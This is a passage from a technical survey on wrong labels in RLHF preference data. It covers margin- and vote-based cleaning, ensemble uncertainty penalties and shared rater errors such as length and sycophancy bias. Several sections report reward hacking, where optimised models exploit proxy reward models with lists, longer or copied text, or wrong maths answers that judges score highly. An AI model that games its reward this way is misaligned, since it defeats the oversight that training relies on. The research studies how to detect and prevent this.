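With natural labels, researchers need indirect evidence that the flags are right. Wang and colleagues found a negative mean margin for about a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs. They divided the data into tenths by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, models trained on the next two were close to guessing, and the rest were useful. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths markedly improved the resulting models. The researchers concluded that the mean margin identifies incorrect labels efficiently.

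But the same thing could happen if every label were right. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 80% of pairs and the models learn to prefer length. The pairs with negative margins are then the 20% in which the shorter response is better. A model trained only on those pairs learns to prefer short responses and agrees with 20% of the validation labels. Reversing the training labels raises agreement to 80%, even though every reversed label is now wrong. The experiment shows that the flagged pairs contradict the main pattern in the data, but they could be either errors or legitimate exceptions.

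Their comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence. It used validation pairs, which the ten models had not trained on. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest mean margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. If GPT-4 was right, 84% of the labels in the lowest group were wrong. *PLC-DPO* reports a similar check on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where its flip weight predicted with an AUROC of 0.779 whether the label disagreed with an independent reward model. GPT-4 and reward models may share preferences, such as for length or flattery, so their agreement doesn't prove that the rater was wrong.

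In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) present PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 methods for cleaning preference data. For each method and each of four datasets, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the preferred responses in the cleaned data, trained it further with DPO, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Five ways of flagging pairs each have two versions, one that removes the flagged pairs and one that reverses their labels. The table shows the average scores for two of these five. The margin method averages each pair's margin across eight reward models trained on the dataset itself and flags the pairs with the lowest averages. The vote method flags a pair when more than half of six publicly available reward models contradict its label.

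| Dataset | No cleaning | Margin, removed | Margin, reversed | Vote, removed | Vote, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH (HH-RLHF) | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged pairs beat reversing them in 16 of 20 comparisons across the five flagging methods: four of five on Anthropic-HH, three on UltraFeedback, all five on PKU-SafeRLHF and four on HelpSteer2. Removing pairs flagged by a majority vote gave the highest score of all 13 methods on every dataset. This fits the argument for using models that haven't trained on the pairs, though a vote among six different models has other advantages too.

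Removing flagged pairs can beat reversing their labels even when up to 71% of the flags are right, so those 16 results don't show that most flags were false. The comparison with uncleaned data is stronger evidence, because reversing labels beat it in only three of 20 cases, one of them by 0.005. Under the simple model above, this means that fewer than half the flags were right. The HH-RLHF result also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding. Reversing low-margin labels improved their reward models, but here it lowered the language model's score from 6.00 to 5.25.

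Yeh and Li favour another explanation, based on reading 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so removing the pair can help but reversing its label can't. They also found that some flagged labels were correct. Poor prompts explain why removing beats reversing, but not why reversing is worse than doing nothing, because swapping two equally bad responses should make little difference.

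The training procedure may contribute. The language model first learns to imitate the preferred response in each pair and then trains on the comparison, so a wrongly reversed label does harm in both stages. A false flag would do less harm in simulations that train only a reward model.

The PKU-SafeRLHF results suggest that false flags weren't the only problem. Reversing the outvoted labels halved the score, from 6.32 to 3.18, even though the reversed labels matched the choices of most of the six strong reward models. The score came from a seventh reward model, which would probably have agreed with many of those labels. A stricter version of the vote, which flagged a pair only when all six models contradicted the label, also roughly halved the score, to 3.27, although it only removed pairs and so couldn't have added any wrong labels. False flags can't easily explain that, but an unstable training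 run might, or a change in the kind of response that the model learned to imitate.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark can't measure recall or false positives, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. They suggest building one in which people have verified some of the labels.

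## Penalising uncertainty while optimising against a noisy proxy

Developers can limit the damage from wrong labels without finding them. They can train several proxy reward models on the uncorrected labels and lower the score of any response on which the proxies disagree. Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a gold reward model and 25% of the labels flipped. Their method worked well, but that doesn't by itself show that uncertainty reveals wrong labels.

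### Three ways to combine five proxies

Coste and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model as gold. They trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters for five epochs, then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against them. At each size, they trained five proxies on identical labels, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

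The researchers compared three ways to turn the five scores into one:

mean: the average of the five scores

worst case: the lowest of the five scores

variance-penalised: the average minus λ times the variance

The table applies them to three answers to the Great Fire question, with invented scores and λ = 0.5. A and B are the earlier answers, and C is a new one that just repeats the year.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
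|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "In 1666." | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| C: "1666! 1666! 1666!" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5.0 | 1.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| B: wrong year, more detail | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

One proxy scores C far too high, so C beats A on the mean but not on the other two objectives. All five proxies score B too high, so B wins on every objective.

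The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single formula,

−b · log(average of e^(−r/b)),

where r runs over the proxies' scores and b sets the degree of caution. As b grows, the result approaches the mean, and as b shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b). For answer C, whose scores are far from normal, the full formula gives 0.72 at b = 1. The variance penalty gives −0.22, which is below every proxy's score and therefore too pessimistic.

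Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b equal to the weight of the KL penalty, though they note the two need not match. With the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues often used, λ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked best for them in best-of-n. The formula shows what each rule assumes, but its default value looks far too cautious for this experiment.

The worst-case rule is also sensitive to arbitrary offsets between the proxies' scores. If one proxy scored every answer to a prompt far lower than the others, its score would always be the lowest, and the ensemble would act as a single model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this with the loss term that *RewardUQ* later adopted. Coste and colleagues describe only the ordinary loss, but the worst-case rule worked well in their experiments, so such offsets probably weren't severe.

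### Results with and without flips

In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% without flipped labels and up to about 75% with them. The worst-case and variance-penalised objectives showed no overoptimisation with up to 12,500 draws. The mean objective did lead to overoptimisation when labels were flipped, because a single faulty proxy can still raise the average.

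Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, both cautious objectives reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single proxy and flipped labels, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The cautious objectives stayed stable when the researchers extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, and ensembles also helped when 35% of the labels were flipped.

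Not all of these gains come from penalising uncertainty. The ensemble mean has no penalty for disagreement, so comparing against it shows what the penalty adds. Coste and colleagues also report how often each ensemble's final response had a higher gold score than a single proxy's. The table gives these win rates for the smallest and largest proxies, with 25% of labels flipped.

| Proxy size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, penalised | PPO, mean | PPO, penalised |
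|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the advantage comes from averaging. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the mean had a win rate of 57.8% against a single proxy and the variance penalty 58.2%, a negligible difference. (A gain of about 75% in average gold score corresponded to a win rate of only 58%.) The penalty matters more in PPO, where it adds seven or eight percentage points to the win rate, although win rates varied by three or four points depending on which single proxy was used for comparison.

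*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why averaging reward models reduces reward hacking (raising the proxy score by exploiting the proxy's errors). The explanation uses a proof that if a proxy's scores are close enough to the gold scores on the original model's responses, the gains from optimising against the proxy carry over to the gold score.

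### Doubt about a response and doubt about a label

Coste and colleagues tracked the ensemble variance on the responses the language model produced during PPO. When they optimised the ensemble mean with no labels flipped, the variance started low and almost tripled. With 25% of labels flipped, it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold. Penalising the variance limited that growth to about 20%.

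The higher starting variance is consistent with flips making each label less informative, which would make the result of training depend more on the random seed. Flips raised the variance but did not make it grow proportionally faster. The growth under the mean suggests that PPO moved towards responses that some proxies overrated. The small growth under the penalty is weaker evidence, because PPO was directly rewarded for keeping the variance low.

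The penalty is based on how uncertain the proxies are about the score of an answer that the language model has just written. Label-error detection needs uncertainty about particular labels in the training data, such as whether a rater was wrong to choose B over A. A better gold curve shows that uncertainty about new answers is useful, but it is only weak evidence that uncertainty about labels might be useful too.

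Five proxies trained on the same flipped labels can disagree about answer C, because nothing in the training data resembles it and each proxy extrapolates from its own starting point. For the Great Fire pair, suppose all five trained on the wrong label. They all rate B higher if they all memorised that label, and they all rate A higher if none did, so the variance is low in both cases. It is high only if some memorised the label and others didn't. When a share q of the proxies has memorised it, the variance of their votes is q(1 − q), which peaks at q = 1/2.

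In the experiments by Ramé and colleagues, reward models matched nearly half of the flipped labels they had trained on. Disagreement between runs could be a good signal of flips if each run memorises a different half, but not if they all memorise the same one. Coste and colleagues could have checked this, because they flipped a quarter of the labels themselves and so could know which ones were wrong. They report variance for the new responses, but not separately for flipped and unflipped training pairs.

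All five proxies train on the same flipped labels, so if the flips happen to favour some feature, the proxies share the resulting error and their agreement hides it. Training each proxy on its own random resample of the data would help. A standard bootstrap resample omits about 37% of the pairs, so for 89% of pairs, some of the five proxies would have trained on the label and others wouldn't. A memorised flip would then show up as a difference between the two groups. Coste and colleagues gave every proxy all the data because training on less gives worse reward models. That is sensible for optimisation, but checking a label this way requires some proxies that weren't trained on it.

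Some measures of uncertainty ignore wrong labels altogether. The Bayesian output layer that did best in most of *RewardUQ*'s tests assigns a response with features z the uncertainty

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = cI + Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the labelled winner and loser, and cI is a constant that keeps H invertible. Flipping a label swaps z⁺ and z⁻. This reverses the sign of their difference, but the difference is multiplied by itself, so the sign cancels. With a frozen language model supplying the features, u is therefore exactly the same whether none of the labels are wrong or a quarter of them are. It measures how well the training pairs cover a response, which is useful for a penalty and useless for finding flips. (This holds for the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tested. The full version also weights each pair by the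 model's predicted probability, which flips do affect.)

Even where ensemble variance responds to flipped labels, five models estimate it poorly. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error of a variance estimated from five normally distributed scores at about 71%. If flipping a label doubled the true variance for that pair, five models would give a flipped pair a higher estimated variance than an unflipped pair only 74% of the time. A reward model with 74% accuracy does about as well by flagging the labels it contradicts. Optimisation tolerates this imprecision better, because a penalty can work by catching only the most extreme disagreements.

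### Errors that every proxy shares

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n. Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human labels and were less optimistic.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. They varied the random seed both in pretraining on general text and in the later training on preferences. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five models from scratch and then trained each one on preferences five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models with different pretraining seeds. A finetune ensemble, the kind that Coste and colleagues used, combines five reward models trained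 from the same pretrained model.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. On the Reddit summaries, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to overrate the same responses. A finetune ensemble, whose members share a pretraining seed, therefore underestimates how uncertain its scores are.

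Pretrain ensembles gave better results. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the largest models beat the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble, as judged by a larger reward model. Both ensembles used the mean reward, which usually performed as well as or better than more cautious rules. Taking the minimum was generally worse, but subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped slightly on Reddit summaries with the smaller models. This may partly explain why caution helped Coste and colleagues, whose proxies were mostly very small.

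In reinforcement learning, the quality score sometimes fell while the ensemble's score rose. This was most common with single models and rarest with pretrain ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues then identified five ways in which the optimised models exploited even the pretrain ensembles:

| Task | What the optimised model did |
|---|---|
| Assistant | wrote about half of its answers as lists |
| Reddit summaries | doubled the length of its summaries |
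| Reddit summaries | copied passages about twice as long from the post |
| News summaries | wrote much shorter summaries |
| News summaries | left out numbers |

Only about 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data used the list format, and the share was roughly the same for preferred and rejected responses. The raters' labels therefore show no obvious preference for lists, so correcting wrong labels might not have prevented this failure. The labels did slightly favour copying, and optimisation greatly amplified that preference.

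Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the language model into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The evidence for lists is less clear than for the other failures. Only three of the five individual members produced the same 50% share when optimised against, and the ensemble in this test used the mean, so a worst-case rule might have done better.

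The difference from the earlier study probably comes partly from the labels. In the simulation, one gold model supplied the labels and scored the results, so if it had favoured lists, favouring lists would have counted as correct. The only rater errors were random flips, which don't consistently favour any feature.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why shared errors stay hidden. Suppose each proxy's error on a response is c + u, where c is the same for every proxy and u is independent. With J proxies,

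variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

If c and u both have a variance of 1 and there are five proxies, the average error has a variance of 1.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. Raising the variance of c to 9 raises the variance of the average error to 9.2 but leaves the disagreement at 0.8. Adding proxies also does little to reduce the average error when they share errors. If any two proxies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five proxies reduce the variance of the average error only as much as 1.7 independent proxies would. Adding more can never reduce it below what two independent proxies would achieve.

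Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal c. The five proxies score answer B at about 2. B may deserve a 2, or it may deserve a 0 and all five overrate it by 2. The scores are the same either way, so only outside information about B can tell the two cases apart.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on maths problems with known answers, so accuracy could be measured without a learned judge. The reward came from several models' evaluations. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the model learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators scored highly even though the answers were wrong.

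### Tests with larger models

Coste and colleagues asked for replications with other datasets and larger language models, and later work covers parts of their experiment. Wolf and colleagues' experiment with repeated retraining used the same gold model but a smaller language model, with 410 million parameters. They also tried averaging the proxies from successive rounds and taking the lowest score. Every design they tested still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after four rounds. *RewardUQ* included models with up to 32 billion parameters but didn't optimise a language model against any of them.

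*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for predicting human or AI ratings of individual responses, using a reward model built on Llama 3. The table gives the share of variation in the ratings that each method explained, counting only the half of its predictions with the lowest estimated uncertainty. UARM, the paper's own method, predicts a range for each rating.

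| Dataset | Random half | Ensemble | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.985 |

The ensemble was only slightly better than picking predictions at random, but it did much better on average squared error on UltraFeedback, with 0.473 against 1.481. UARM is meant to reduce the influence of uncertain rewards during reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that it reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only the predictions, and they leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

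*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to combining the two kinds of uncertainty by lowering a reward both when the ensemble disagrees and when annotators' ratings vary. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in simple grid worlds, and almost no safety violations with up to 30% annotation noise. But grid worlds are very different from language, and measuring how much annotators vary requires more than one label per pair, which most preference datasets don't provide.

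None of these studies uses larger models to repeat the combination of a gold model, known label flips and penalised optimisation. The evidence that overoptimisation can be nearly eliminated therefore comes from proxies with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

### Asking a stronger judge

A system can also use its reward model's uncertainty to decide when to consult a second model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 6,800 human-labelled pairs. The model takes both responses as input and predicts the difference in their scores, which avoids arbitrary offsets. Its uncertainty grows with a pair's distance from the training data. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate language model.

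On RM-Bench, a test of responses with subtle errors and misleading differences in style, the small model alone was 68.0% accurate and DeepSeek-R1 was 88.1% accurate. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. The uncertainty therefore identifies pairs that the small model tends to get wrong.

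The benefit for the final language model was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar number of random pairs. When the judge decided a random 6% of pairs, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than without the judge. Consulting a better judge shouldn't make the results worse, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

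This system doesn't check labels either. If the Great Fire pair were in the training data with the wrong label, it would be very close to that data, so the system would be unlikely to send it to the judge. Xu and colleagues also suggest sending uncertain pairs to human annotators, but they mean new pairs that the dataset doesn't yet cover.

Routing by uncertainty also misses confident mistakes. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose having experts label the kinds of responses that optimisation is likely to produce. They take responses from a model optimised against the judge, giving extra weight to the rarer ones, and use the experts' labels to correct the judge before the final optimisation.

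They illustrate the advantage with a simple model in which the judge overrates a set of bad responses that the original language model seldom produces. Suppose there are 100 such responses with a combined probability of one in a thousand. By their formulas, about 1,500 labels chosen this way would find and correct all of them with 95% probability. Even 71,000 labels on ordinary responses would probably leave several uncorrected, and strong optimisation would then find them. The method assumes that the judge's errors stay within a known range, which developers usually can't verify. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with the chosen labels reduced reward hacking, but using labels on ordinary responses did not.

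## What random noise leaves out: errors that raters share

Most of the detection tests so far used random flips, but people's mistakes often have causes, and the same cause can mislead many raters. If the Pudding Lane detail persuades one rater to choose answer B, it will probably persuade others. A shared error is a mistake that many raters make in the same cases because it follows from features of the responses. A reward model can learn those features from the labels and then make the same mistake.

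### The same error rate, a different result

Suppose 250 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label because of random flips, and a proxy that hasn't memorised individual labels ranks 90% of pairs correctly. The proxy disagrees with 225 of the 250 wrong labels and, by mistake, with 75 of the 750 correct ones, so three quarters of the 300 labels it flags are in fact wrong.

Now suppose all 250 wrong labels favour a worse but longer answer, and the proxy has learned to score the longer answer higher in 90% of such cases. It agrees with 225 of the wrong labels and contradicts only 25. If it still contradicts 75 correct labels, only a quarter of the 100 labels it flags are wrong. A quarter of all labels are wrong, so picking 100 pairs at random would find just as many errors on average.

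Random flips leave about three quarters of the labels correct on any kind of pair, so the proxy can learn the right ranking from the majority. But when raters share errors, most labels on one kind of pair can be wrong even though three quarters of all labels are right. More data then makes detection worse, because the proxy learns the raters' rule more exactly and its rankings contradict even fewer of the wrong labels.

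Ensemble variance stays low because every proxy learns the same rule. Checking each label with a proxy that didn't train on it doesn't help either, because that proxy learns the rule from the other labels.

Real labels probably contain both kinds of error. The table keeps the 250 wrong labels and varies how many of them are shared.

| Share of errors that are shared | Wrong labels caught | False alarms | Precision |
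|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| 25% | 175 | 75 | 70% |
| 50% | 125 | 75 | 63% |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| 100% | 25 | 75 | 25% |

Precision falls slowly at first, so a developer who reviews only the flagged labels could easily miss the problem. When half the errors are shared, most flags are still right, but the detector misses half of the wrong labels. Correcting the flagged labels therefore leaves fewer errors, but about 112 of the 125 that remain favour the longer answer.

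Random and shared errors can also reinforce each other. Wu found that random swaps made a reward model's scores depend more on length, which could strengthen a preference for length caused by raters' shared mistakes.

### Do raters make the same mistakes?

One way to look for shared errors is to see how much a vote helps, because voting removes independent mistakes but not shared ones. Stiennon and colleagues usually had one labeler judge each pair of summaries, but some pairs had several. On those pairs, single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. (The 77% agreement for single labelers in the first section comes from a different set of summaries.)

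If the researchers were always right and each labeler erred independently 28% of the time, a majority of three would be right with probability

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 81%.

The vote therefore helped less than it should have, possibly because the labelers shared errors. For example, if all labelers were wrong about the same 21% of pairs and each was right 92% of the time on the rest, a single labeler would score 72% and the vote 77%.

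Uneven difficulty could produce the same two figures. If labelers were right 89% of the time on half the pairs and 55% of the time on the other half, with independent errors, the vote would again reach 77%. Difficulty did vary, and agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient labelers on the easiest.

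But the labelers also agreed with one another 72% of the time, whereas the shared-error example implies 88% agreement and the difficulty example 65%.

The researchers' inconsistency explains the figures better. Suppose every person, labeler or researcher, independently picks the more popular answer 83% of the time. Any two people then agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three labelers agrees with a researcher 78% of the time. The researchers actually agreed with one another 73% of the time, and this model comes within one percentage point of every reported figure without assuming any shared errors.

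The gap between 77% and 81% is therefore only weak evidence of shared errors. It isn't evidence against them either, because labelers and researchers may make the same mistakes, and their agreement rates don't measure that.

An experiment that changes a feature of the responses gives better evidence. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in the resulting summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

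Crowdworkers missed some factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written without special instructions, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more. This mistake remained even after the study combined several crowdworkers' marks for each answer, as expected when raters share an error.

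Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that causation could go in either direction, since good answers may sound more assertive. The researchers who designed the experiment also supplied the reference judgements, which they concede aren't strictly unbiased. Because crowdworkers marked errors in individual answers, the results don't show how many preference labels assertive wording would reverse.

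Raters' working conditions could also cause shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may shift their preferences in the same direction on certain kinds of prompt. In its example, a response's chance of being preferred rises from 50% to 53%. Nobody could detect that shift in a single label, but a Bradley–Terry model would learn to raise the response's reward by 0.12 relative to the alternative. If the shift recurs across many prompts, the reward model will consistently favour that kind of response.

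### Flips towards longer or more flattering answers

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested detection on injected errors that share a bias, in two experiments with 15,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF. In the first, they took a fifth of the pairs and made the longer response the winner in all of them, which reversed 6.56% of the labels in the dataset. In the second, they reversed 4.17% of the labels in favour of the more sycophantic response. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated sycophancy, meaning how much a response flattered or agreed with the user. The researchers then trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each dataset for four epochs.

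Their detector uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a separate validation set would change if one training pair counted slightly more. The influence of pair i is

−g_valᵀ H⁻¹ g_i,

where g_i is the gradient of the loss on that pair, g_val is the gradient of the validation loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that the pair makes the model worse on the validation set, so its label is suspicious. H is far too large to invert for a language model, so the researchers approximated the inverse and compressed the gradients.

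They compared this with four simpler signals. The first, low confidence, is a low predicted probability for the labelled winner, and it ranks pairs in the same order as the margin. The second, entropy, is highest when the model gives each response a 50% chance. The other two measure how far a training pair's internal features lie from those of the validation pairs. The table gives each method's AUC (another name for AUROC).

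| Method | Length flips | Sycophancy flips |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence functions also beat GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, which judged the pairs directly after seeing a few examples. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions found 5 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 26 points more than Gemini-1.5-Pro. For the sycophancy flips, the differences were 15 and 12 points, respectively.

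Even with an AUC of 0.8, reviewers have a lot to read when errors are rare. To catch 80% of the length flips, the method also has to flag a third of the other pairs. Reviewers would have to read about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only one in seven would contain an injected error. For sycophancy, they would have to read more than half the dataset, and only about one in 16 of those pairs would contain an injected error.

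Confidence and entropy scored low in the length experiment, but its reward model did no better than guessing and wouldn't have found random flips either. The low scores therefore can't show that shared errors defeat a reward model's own signals. Min and colleagues report accuracy separately for validation pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and those in which they preferred the longer one. Trained on the original labels, the model scored 58.5% on the first group and 41.8% on the second, which averages to 49% when weighted by the number of pairs.

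In the sycophancy experiment, the model trained on the flipped labels was about 64% accurate on validation pairs that differed in sycophancy. If the flips had been random and the pairs unseen in training, flagging every label the model disagreed with would therefore have given an AUC of about 0.64. The confidence signal's AUC was 0.585, which isn't far below that, and memorisation over four epochs might explain the difference. Running the same detector on the same number of random flips would show how much of the shortfall comes from the kind of error.

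### What the validation set contributes

Influence functions did well largely because of how the validation pairs were chosen. For the length experiment, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which people had preferred the less sycophantic one. As few as 50 pairs were enough for accurate detection, provided they were of these kinds.

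When the researchers replaced the concise validation set with one in which the longer response always won, the AUC for length flips fell from 0.800 to 0.202. This almost reversed the original result, as the method now usually scored unflipped labels as more suspicious than flipped ones. With concise pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was 0.620.

The validation set therefore adds knowledge that the raters' labels lack, because someone has to suspect that raters overrate length and then choose validation pairs that favour brevity. That knowledge is useful even without a reward model. In every injected length error, the longer response is labelled the winner, so flagging all pairs with that label would give an AUC of roughly 0.64 to 0.70, depending on how often people in the dataset preferred the shorter response. This would beat all four simpler signals, but not influence functions.

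Min and colleagues also reversed the labels of the most suspicious pairs and retrained the reward model. When they reversed 9.84% of the labels, one and a half times the number they had flipped, accuracy on the concise validation pairs rose from 49.9% to 64.1%. The original labels had given only 58.5%, so they suggest that the method also corrected some of the raters' own length errors. But they had used the same concise pairs to choose which labels to reverse, so improvement on those pairs is weak evidence for this. Accuracy on pairs in which the longer response won fell from 44.9% to 38.1%.

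A survey of the original, unflipped data gives stronger evidence. Four people judged the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random pairs from each dataset, without seeing the original labels.

| Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random, length dataset | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flagged for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, sycophancy dataset | 33 | 59 | 8 |

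Labels flagged for length were wrong 3.6 times as often as randomly chosen ones, so at least some of the mistakes in HH-RLHF are probably related to response length. The result for sycophancy was weaker, at 1.7 times. Two of the four judges were among the paper's authors, and they may have expected the shorter or less flattering response to be better. The survey also can't measure what share of all the errors in the dataset the method would find.

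### Which errors a model copies

A proxy can copy a shared error only if it can learn the rule behind the error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study by OpenAI researchers, examined this by training models on labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. The tests used science questions and other language tasks instead of preference pairs, but the training problem is similar.

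In the first experiment, the researchers extracted internal features from a language model and trained a simple classifier, the supervisor, on only some of them. A second classifier, the student, could use all the features and learned from the supervisor's labels. The student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with randomly flipped labels at the same rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

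They then combined the two by adding random flips to a supervisor's labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because training averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers reversed labels on several language tasks at the same error rate as a real weak model. They reversed either random labels or those on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the prompts about which a strong model was most or least confident. The results varied widely. Students learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a weak model's ordinary mistakes. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving during training. The researchers note that random noise is easy to learn from but very unlike human error.

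But some systematic errors are hard to copy. When smaller language models supplied the labels, larger student models agreed with the mistaken labels less often than smaller students did. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an account in which a student corrects its teacher's mistakes when it can't fit them without making extra errors.

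A proxy can easily fit raters' length bias, because length differs in almost every pair and one rule covers many mistakes. A widespread misconception about one obscure event is harder to fit, and if it affects only a few pairs, the proxy may treat it much like a random flip, even if every rater shares it. Larger proxies might resist some shared errors for the same reason, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, which could make human mistakes easier to copy.

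Errors that raters share can also undermine theoretical guarantees. Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can identify flipped labels even when the flips depend on features of the pair. The proof covers a linear model with very strong preferences and assumes that the initial fit points in the correct direction. Shared errors can make that assumption false, because the initial fit comes from the same labels.

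The data alone can't show which labels are wrong. In the extreme case, a model that reverses all the preferences and treats every label as wrong explains the data as well as one that treats every label as right. RW-DPO chooses between them by starting from ordinary training, which treats the labels as right. That is reasonable when most labels are right on every kind of pair, but not when nearly all the labels on one kind of pair are wrong.

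### Simulated raters with structured errors

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for teaching simulated robots from preferences, includes a rater with a systematic fault. The benchmark starts with a perfect teacher that always picks whichever of two short clips has the higher true reward, then defines five departures from it.

| Departure | What the simulated teacher does |
|---|---|
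| Stochastic | picks a winner with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | reverses its answer at random, usually 10% of the time |
| Skip | gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | calls a tie when the clips are close |
| Myopic | gives more weight to the end of each clip |

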